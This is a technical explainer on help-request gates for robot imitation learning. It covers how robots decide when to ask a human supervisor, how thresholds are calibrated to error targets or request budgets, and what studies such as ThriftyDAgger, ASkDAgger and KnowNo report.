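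LazyDAgger's nine failed attempts follow a similar pattern. Based on the averages, each included about 1.2 requests, and the supervisor acted for about 17 steps and the robot for about 157 before the 175-step limit ended the attempt. The robot typically got help once, then acted for most of the attempt without finishing the task or asking again.

None of this shows how ThriftyDAgger's failures would change with its budget. Hoque and colleagues used α = 0.01 in every experiment and left the effect of other values to future work.

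### Errors that never trigger a request

In the cloth-folding trials by Hoque and colleagues, missed requests caused two failures in ten with LazyDAgger's gate and three in ten with SafeDAgger's, and no hand-back rule could have prevented them. The classifier did catch the most obvious mistakes. Without help, seven of ten trials ended because the robot tried to pick up the cloth at a point well away from it, but no trial ended this way with either gate. The missed errors must have been harder to distinguish from ordinary behavior for a classifier trained on only 20 demonstrations and altered copies of their images. Their true discrepancy was high, so the classifier probably needed better training data. Lowering the request threshold and retraining the classifier would have caught them if their true discrepancy had been just below the threshold.

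### Robots tested at several request rates

Recent studies have varied the request rate while keeping the robot's policy fixed, which removes the main confound in the ring task. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested eight rules for requesting help on the same 300 simulated attempts at ten tabletop tasks. The robot ran π0.5, a pretrained policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. After a request, a stronger policy took over briefly and then handed back control. The table gives the success rates for four of the rules when the robot got help in about 10%, 20% or 30% of attempts. Without help, the robot succeeded in 88.7% of attempts.

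| Rule for requesting help | About 10% | About 20% | About 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAConf (estimated chance of success) | 94.7% | 94.3% | 92.0% |
| DeepSVDD (difference from successful runs) | 93.0% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| At a fixed moment | 91.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| At random | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.0% |

The robot failed 34 of the 300 attempts without help. Helping in 10% of attempts could prevent at most 30 of these failures, so at least four would remain. VLAConf's rule left 16 and random requests left 31, so the choice of rule mattered a great deal at this rate. Tripling the help brought no further benefit with VLAConf and may have reduced success, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

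One possible reason is that a brief takeover can disrupt a run that would have succeeded. With help in every attempt, the success rate was 92.3%, compared with 97.7% when the stronger policy did the whole task. The results for VLAConf and DeepSVDD may also be too favourable, because Huang and colleagues matched each help rate exactly by ranking the attempts by their highest risk score over the entire run, which isn't available until the run ends.

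*MOON* (2026) reports a similar peak for simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. An alarm starts an automatic recovery procedure instead of calling a person. On one of two test sets, the robot reached its goal in 63.8% of runs without alarms. The paper also gives the share of all runs that had an alarm and the share of otherwise successful runs that had one. The fourth column shows the share of failures that raised no alarm, calculated from these figures with the formula for the request rate.

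| Alarm level | Runs with an alarm | False alarms among successful runs | Failures with no alarm | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.3% | 5.5% | 65% | 66.9% |
| 7.5% | 23.3% | 9.4% | 52% | 67.9% |
| 10% | 28.7% | 13.0% | 44% | 69.0% |
| 12.5% | 30.7% | 14.7% | 41% | 67.8% |

More alarms always meant fewer missed failures, but the gains shrank. Going from the third row to the fourth added alarms in 2% of runs, and more than half of these were false. Success fell by 1.2 points, perhaps because the recovery procedure spoiled more runs than it rescued. The second test set also had its highest success rate at the middle of three alarm levels. A human helper might do less harm after a false alarm by seeing that nothing is wrong and letting the robot continue.

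*Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* reports a test at the opposite end of the curve, where no failure goes undetected. The π0.5 policy failed 9 of 200 simulated attempts on its own. With the gate on, the robot requested help from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, in 61 attempts, and all 139 attempts without a request succeeded.

Most of those requests were unnecessary. Astra handed control straight back in 48 of the 61 attempts. When the researchers restarted the robot from the states where it had first asked for help, it finished the task alone in 78% of trials. On one group of easy tasks, it requested help in 38% of attempts even though it could finish alone 96% of the time. The requests also slowed the robot from 8.3 steps a second to 2.6 on average. Five attempts still failed after a request. Detecting every failure raised the success rate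 only from 95.5% to 97.5%, because the helper couldn't always fix the problems the gate detected.

How a gate combines its scores also affects the trade-off between missed errors and false requests. ThriftyDAgger requests help if either novelty or risk is high. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tests a gate that raises an alarm only when two scores, one based on observations and one on actions, are both high. This gate predicted 91% of failures and raised far fewer false alarms than a version that needed only one high score. The paper recommends requiring only one high score when a failure could injure someone or break expensive equipment, because that version reacts sooner and misses fewer failures.

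A better gate can reduce requests without this tradeoff. In the outdoor study with the Spot robot, the learned policy raised fewer alerts than the fixed rules, and the robot explored more ground. Jiang and colleagues found that 47% of alerts with the fixed rules led the participant to intervene and the robot to make progress afterwards, compared with 63% with the learned policy. Multiplying these shares by the average number of alerts gives roughly eight useful and nine wasted alerts per session with the fixed rules, and seven useful and four wasted with the learned policy. Nearly all of the reduction came from wasted alerts. Making the fixed rules stricter would probably have removed useful alerts as well.

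The robot can also ask a question that demands less of the person than a takeover. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), it can first ask the person to clarify the task, and it requests an intervention only if none of its candidate actions would complete the task. When the robot had to move a cup, the person controlled it for 6% of the steps, compared with 16% under EnsembleDAgger. The 6% figure excludes the attention the person spends on clarifying questions, which is also part of the supervisor burden.

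### How missed errors slow learning

An undetected error does more harm while the robot is still learning. In SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the policy trains only on states in which the supervisor acted. When the robot makes a mistake without requesting help, the data contain no correction, so the robot is likely to repeat the mistake.

Suppose one kind of error occurs at 0.5% of steps and the robot needs ten corrections to learn to avoid it. A gate that catches 80% of these errors supplies ten corrections in 2,500 steps on average. A gate that catches 40% takes 5,000 steps, or nearly three hours at 2 seconds a step. If the gate always gives this kind of error a low score, the robot gets no corrections for it. The classifier in SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger also lacks these corrections in its training data, so retraining may not enable the gate to detect the error either. The error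 can then persist for as long as the robot runs, unless someone checks some of the steps where the robot did not request help.

The block-stacking experiment with ThriftyDAgger shows how this can affect the trained robot. The table also includes the share of training episodes that failed even though the supervisor was available. The counts of supervisor steps exclude the initial demonstrations.

| Gate | Requests | Supervisor steps | Training episodes that failed | Success alone after training |
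|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 201 | 2,858 | 1% | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 153 | 4,196 | 8% | 52% |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 109 | 841 | 41% | 31% |
| LazyDAgger | 85 | 1,263 | 52% | 40% |
| SafeDAgger | 574 | 2,710 | 60% | 3% |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 37 | 1,922 | 67% | 8% |

The gates that made more requests mostly trained better robots, except for SafeDAgger, which made by far the most requests and trained the worst robot. The share of failed training episodes predicts the results better than the number of requests does. An episode that fails despite an available supervisor contains at least one problem that nobody fully corrected, and the training data lack the actions that would have led to success.

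The amount of data explains less of the difference in success. Hoque and colleagues trained one robot on demonstrations alone, using 3,532 recorded actions, and it succeeded in 5% of attempts. The risk-only gate collected almost the same total, including its initial demonstrations, and reached 8%. LazyDAgger reached 40% with 2,940. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the 32-point gap between LazyDAgger and the risk-only gate suggests that corrections in the right states help far more than additional data elsewhere.

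LazyDAgger's tests with different thresholds also support this. Hoque and colleagues attribute the lower rewards at high request thresholds to infrequent requests. A higher threshold saves supervisor time in each episode, but the robot may need more episodes to reach the same quality, and it makes more uncorrected mistakes while learning.

Extra help early in training may therefore reduce the help needed later. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots. In the first round of tests, the system needed more human intervention than an earlier method called Sirius, which the paper attributes to a procedure that rewinds the robot. After two more rounds of training, its intervention rate had fallen by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. The two systems differ in other ways, so the early interventions may not be the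 cause. A supervisor with a fixed number of minutes per hour might also be unable to provide the extra help, and the robot would then have to train for fewer hours a day or start with easier tasks.

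## Setting the threshold by missed errors instead of requests

Instead of setting a request budget, the user can fix the share of errors the gate must catch, or the combined success rate of robot and supervisor, and let the number of requests vary. Suppose a gate triggers requests for 90% of wrong actions and 5% of correct ones. When the robot is wrong at 10% of steps, the gate triggers requests at 13.5% of steps. When the robot's error rate falls to 1%, the request rate falls to 5.9%.

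Most gates can't use such a target because nobody labels the robot's actions as right or wrong. When SafeDAgger or ThriftyDAgger calls the supervisor, the supervisor acts without judging the robot's plan. In ASkDAgger, the robot shows its plan with each request, for example by marking on an image where it would pick up and place an object. The supervisor approves or rejects the plan, so every request yields a label. A component called S-Aware Gating uses these labels to set the request threshold.

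### How S-Aware Gating works

Luijkx and colleagues recalculate the threshold before every decision, in five steps:

1. Take a window of recent decisions, long enough to include a minimum number of useful labels (15 in their robot experiments). If the target is a share of errors caught, only rejected plans count toward this minimum.
2. Correct old scores for their trend. A linear regression estimates how much the score changes with each update of the policy. If it falls by 0.002 per update, a score of 0.60 from 50 updates ago becomes 0.50.
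3. Fit a logistic regression to the labelled decisions. This gives an S-shaped curve for the probability that a plan with a given score is wrong.
4. For each decision at which nobody was asked, draw a label at random with the probability the curve gives. A plan with a 10% chance of being wrong counts as an error in about one draw out of ten.
5. Find the threshold that meets the target on the real and sampled labels together. Repeat the draw several times and use the median threshold.

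Suppose the supervisor has rejected plans with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and approved one with 0.7. Four more decisions, with scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, have no label. The target is to catch at least 75% of errors.

| Draw | Sampled errors | Errors in total | Errors to catch | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | none | 3 | 3 | 0.6 |

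The median is 0.6. The actual algorithm interpolates between scores, but the principle is the same. Without the sampled labels, the calculation would leave out most errors the gate missed, and the threshold would be too high.

### Choosing between sensitivity, specificity and success

The user can give S-Aware Gating one of three targets, two of which are sensitivity and specificity. A sensitivity target sets the share of errors that lead to a request, and it suits work in which a missed error has serious consequences. A specificity target sets the share of correct plans that the robot carries out without asking, and it suits a supervisor who is hard to interrupt. When errors are rare, a specificity target works almost like a request budget, because a specificity of 99% allows needless requests at just under 1% of decisions.

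A success target is the lowest acceptable share of correct decisions by the robot and supervisor together, assuming the supervisor is always right. It suits users who care about the overall result, not who produced it. The table compares it with a sensitivity target.

| Robot's error rate | Undetected errors at 90% sensitivity | Sensitivity needed for 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 75% |
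| 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 0% |

A fixed sensitivity misses more errors when the robot performs badly. A success target keeps the number of undetected errors constant, but requests for help stop, apart from random checks, once the robot reaches the target without help. The target also applies to single decisions, so at 95%, only about 77% of five-decision tasks would be free of errors.

### Why some requests must be random

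Luijkx and colleagues have the robot ask at random, with a fixed probability p_rand at every decision, as well as at high scores. If it asked only at high scores, the supervisor would never judge a low-scoring plan, so the labels would contain no missed errors and the gate would appear to catch every error.

Random requests catch some errors themselves, so the gate can catch slightly fewer. Let σ_γ be the share of errors whose score reaches the threshold. Of the remaining 1 − σ_γ, random requests catch a share p_rand on average. The total should equal the target σ_des:

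σ_des = σ_γ + p_rand(1 − σ_γ)

Solving for the gate's share gives:

σ_γ = (σ_des − p_rand) / (1 − p_rand)

For a target of 0.9 with 20% random requests, σ_γ is 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Of 100 errors, the gate catches 87.5 on average and random requests catch 2.5 of the other 12.5. The same correction applies to a success target.

Random requests also limit the targets the user can set. The robot asks about a random share p_rand of plans, whether or not they are correct, so sensitivity can't be lower than p_rand and specificity can't be higher than 1 − p_rand. If p_rand is 20%, at least one correct plan in five leads to a needless request.

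### How many random checks a small error rate needs

S-Aware Gating estimates missed errors with a fitted curve. To verify the result without the curve, a user can check a random sample of the steps where the gate did not trigger a request and count the errors. The table shows how many independent checks this takes for an error rate of around 1%.

| Goal | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, if no check finds an error | 299 |
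| Show the same if one check finds an error | 473 |
| Estimate a rate of 1% to within 0.5 points, with 95% confidence | about 1,520 |
| Estimate a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 points | 9,900 |

The first figure comes from 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The minimum number of checks is 299, and a good robot can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 0.5%, all 299 checks come out clean only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, that rises to 74%.

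This many checks use up a small request budget. The next table shows how long the robot must run, at 2 seconds a step, to collect 299 checks.

| Request budget | Half the budget for checks | A tenth of the budget for checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 33 hours | 166 hours |
| 0.19% of steps | 175 hours | 874 hours |

Using half the budget for checks leaves the gate half as many requests for errors it can recognise. The checks hardly make up for this, because at a rate of 0.5% they catch one missed error in 200. The robot will also have retrained long before most of these periods end, and checks on an old policy are weak evidence about the new one.

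Reviewing recordings takes much less time, provided the supervisor can recognise errors from them. In an engine assembly experiment by Luijkx and colleagues, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average. At that pace, a supervisor could judge 299 recorded plans in 18 minutes, with no handoffs between them. The review comes too late to prevent those errors, but it leaves the whole live budget for requests. The user can also check recordings that scored just below the threshold more often than those with very low scores, provided they weight each result by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

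### Does the gate reach its target?

Luijkx and colleagues first tested S-Aware Gating on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a program that learned to recognise the digits. The program received images in batches of 128, requested the correct label for uncertain images and for a random 10% of all images, and retrained after every fifth batch. They tried nine targets from 0.1 to 0.9 in each mode and repeated each test ten times. The table gives the average sensitivity over the whole training run for the full method and for versions with one step removed.

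| Target | Full method | Without sampled labels | Without trend correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.171 | 0.272 |
| 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.236 | 0.448 |
| 0.7 | 0.695 | 0.350 | 0.655 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.880 |

The full method kept sensitivity within one percentage point of every target. Removing the sampled labels worsened this match far more than removing the trend correction, which mattered mainly early in training, when scores fell quickly. With random requests raised to 20%, a target of 0.1 produced a sensitivity of 0.2, the lowest value possible at that rate.

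High sensitivity required many unnecessary requests. At a target of 0.9, the reported figures imply that the program requested labels for about 45% of the images it had classified correctly. MNIST is also an easier case than a robot, because misclassifying one digit doesn't affect which digit comes next.

The second test used simulated robot arms that packed objects into boxes or put blocks into bowls according to written instructions. The target was a sensitivity of 0.9 with 20% random requests. Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting, with 300 demonstrations each, and report that sensitivity stayed at the desired level on all four tasks. They measured sensitivity over the latest 50 errors. This gives a standard error of about four percentage points for a single policy, so the test could not reveal small deviations. The supervisor was a program that tried out each plan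 in the simulator and then reset the scene, so it could judge plans more reliably than a person could.

ASkDAgger's policies did at least as well as those of SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger and needed far fewer new demonstrations from the supervisor. This doesn't show that the gate was better, because one of the weaker comparison methods used the same gate and much of the gain came from reusing the robot's plans as training data. The supervisor could relabel a plan that was wrong for the given instruction but right for another. Relabelling raised the average reward on tasks with unfamiliar objects by 62%.

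In the engine assembly test, a person supervised a real robot arm that inserted coloured bolts into a 3D-printed engine block. With the same settings, the gate's sensitivity again tracked its target over 150 demonstrations. This is the most realistic evidence for the method, but it comes from one simplified task.

### Where the method can fail

The supervisor has to judge a plan before the robot carries it out. That is feasible for "pick up the red bolt and insert it at location 4" but not for a small change in steering angle. Plans like the bolt instruction also come slowly enough for frequent checks. The assembly robot made a decision about every 33 seconds, or roughly 109 an hour. Checking 20% of them takes nearly nine minutes, including a ten-second handoff before and after each check. At the same rate, a robot that decides every 2 seconds would need more than two hours of checking for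 each hour of work. Luijkx and colleagues recommend the method for choosing among ready-made skills such as grasping or inserting, not for low-level control.

Confident errors are harder to handle because a logistic curve can only rise or only fall as the score increases. Suppose a robot is usually right at medium scores but confidently picks the wrong bolt whenever two colours look alike. The curve can't show a peak of errors at the lowest scores, so it assigns some of them to medium scores. The threshold then falls, and the robot asks for help more often at medium scores, where it is usually right, but still doesn't ask when it is confidently wrong.

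The user can detect whether the curve underestimates errors at low scores by sorting the random checks by score. If 60 checks in the lowest third turn up eight errors and the curve predicts one, lowering the threshold is a poor solution, because the robot would have to ask for help almost all the time. The robot needs a different score or more training on those cases.

### Calibrating to a success rate

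S-Aware Gating adapts while the robot learns but has no formal guarantee. Conformal calibration provides a guarantee by testing the robot on labelled examples before use. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, an influential early version for robots that receive spoken or written instructions. A language model proposes up to four next steps, adds the option "not listed here", and gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cutoff. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

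The cutoff comes from 400 examples with known answers. Each example's score is one minus the probability of the right option. For a success rate of 85%, the basic rule takes the 341st smallest score, because 401 × 0.85 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.92, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 8%. Ren and colleagues made the cutoff slightly stricter so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular set of examples. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest probability that the right option received at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

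The guarantee holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. The guarantee requires that new tasks come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last condition did not always hold in a kitchen test with a target of 85%. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76%, and it asked for help in 67%.

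*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* addresses this weakness and lets the robot clarify an instruction before requesting a takeover. Its options are the predicted results of movements the robot can make, plus "none of the above". If the descriptions of those results are accurate, the method guarantees that the options it keeps include every right one in a chosen share of cases. The calibration used 80 scenarios for a target of 85%. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and with 80 scenarios the true rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Retraining changes the available movements, so the calibration has to be repeated each time.

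The closest successor for a gate with a single threshold comes from Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their gate score is a prediction of action discrepancy, as in SafeDAgger, but they choose the threshold by counting failed runs:

1. Fix ten candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Run the robot, with help available, on every calibration task at each threshold. Count the failures and requests.
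3. For each threshold, calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit.
4. Keep the thresholds for which this probability is at most 0.5%. Dividing a 5% error allowance among ten candidates gives this figure.
5. Choose the remaining threshold with the fewest requests.

To pass the test at a failure limit of 10%, each threshold needs at least 51 runs without a failure, or 510 for all ten. Fifty are not quite enough, because 0.9⁵⁰ is 0.52%. At a limit of 1%, the minimum rises to 528 runs per threshold. If no threshold passes, the user needs more runs, more cautious candidates or a less ambitious target.

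Liu and colleagues tested the method with three robot policies on four groups of simulated tasks, using another trained policy as the supervisor. Success reached the target in 11 of 12 cases and fell 1.1 points short in the other. The targets were modest, usually at least five points above what the robot achieved alone, but reaching them took a lot of help. One policy's average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the supervisor choosing the action at 49% of decisions. Random requests at the same rate raised success only to 65.5%, so using the score to time requests did make the help more effective.

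The margins in these results are surprisingly small. Liu and colleagues set aside 200 demonstrations per task group for calibration. If they ran each once, a threshold needed at least 175 successes (87.5%) to pass for an 80% target. In the final evaluation, the three groups with that target reached 83.2%, 78.9% and 83.1%. Either the calibration used more runs, or the chosen thresholds did worse in the evaluation than in calibration. A user should therefore test a threshold on new runs even after it passes calibration.

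| Method | What the user sets | Formal guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-Aware Gating | Sensitivity, specificity or success per decision | None | Correct labels, and a logistic curve that fits |
| Ren and colleagues | Share of tasks completed | Holds with 99% confidence | Similar new tasks, correct answers, and a robot that can carry out the plan |
| *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | How often the options kept include every right one | Holds on average over calibration sets | Similar new tasks, accurate descriptions, and recalibration after retraining |
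| Liu and colleagues | Highest share of failed runs | Holds with 95% confidence | Independent calibration runs under the conditions of use, and an unchanged policy |

The three formal guarantees all depend on calibration conditions matching those in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this kind of assumption is less plausible when decisions follow one another. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by how far the distribution of the robot's errors has shifted, but a user rarely knows the size of this shift. Liu and colleagues keep the guarantee valid by running new calibration tasks each time they add the supervisor's corrections to the robot's memory, but with a human supervisor every round would take hundreds of supervised runs.

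Conformal calibration also doesn't always control errors. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to unlabeled states, so the level the user chooses is a nominal request rate. With regular recalibration, requests largely stopped falling as the robot improved, so the method calibrates once and keeps the threshold fixed.

### When the error target and the budget conflict

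A user who sets both an error target and a request budget may find that no threshold satisfies both. The following procedure shows how large the conflict is and what to change.

1. Estimate the robot's error rate, p, from requests and random checks together. If the robot asks at 2% of steps and half of those plans are wrong, that accounts for 1% of steps. If random checks find errors in 1.5% of the remaining 98%, p is about 2.5%.
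2. Subtract the highest acceptable rate of undetected errors. The result is the share of steps at which the supervisor has to correct an error. If it exceeds the budget, even a perfect gate can't meet both limits.
3. Subtract that share from the budget. What remains has to cover false requests and random checks. The table shows this for a budget of 2% and a limit of 1% undetected errors.

| Robot's error rate | Errors to catch | Left for false requests and checks |
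|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | impossible |
| 3% | 2% | nothing |
| 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 1% | none | 2% |

4. On labelled steps, find the threshold that catches enough errors and count its false requests. If they fit into what remains, use that threshold and confirm the result on new runs.
5. If they don't fit, first try to change the conditions. Shorter interventions allow more requests in the same time. Running the robot for half of each hour roughly doubles the help available per step. Easier tasks or more demonstrations lower the error rate, and a better gate score reduces false requests.
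6. If the conflict remains, decide which limit to relax according to the damage an error can do. Where an error could injure someone or ruin the work, keep the error target and have the robot wait in a safe position until the supervisor is free. The cost is then idle time. Where errors are cheap to undo, keep the budget, write down the expected number of missed errors, and plan inspections to find them.

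Many robots do both kinds of work. Their software can use two request thresholds, a lower one from the error target and a higher one from the budget. Above the higher threshold, the robot calls the supervisor at once. Between the two, it sets aside any task in which an error would be serious and continues with the others. The supervisor can then deal with the waiting tasks in one visit, which takes two context switches in total instead of two per task. If the queue grows from one visit to the next, the robot needs more help than the supervisor can give, and the user should return to step 5.
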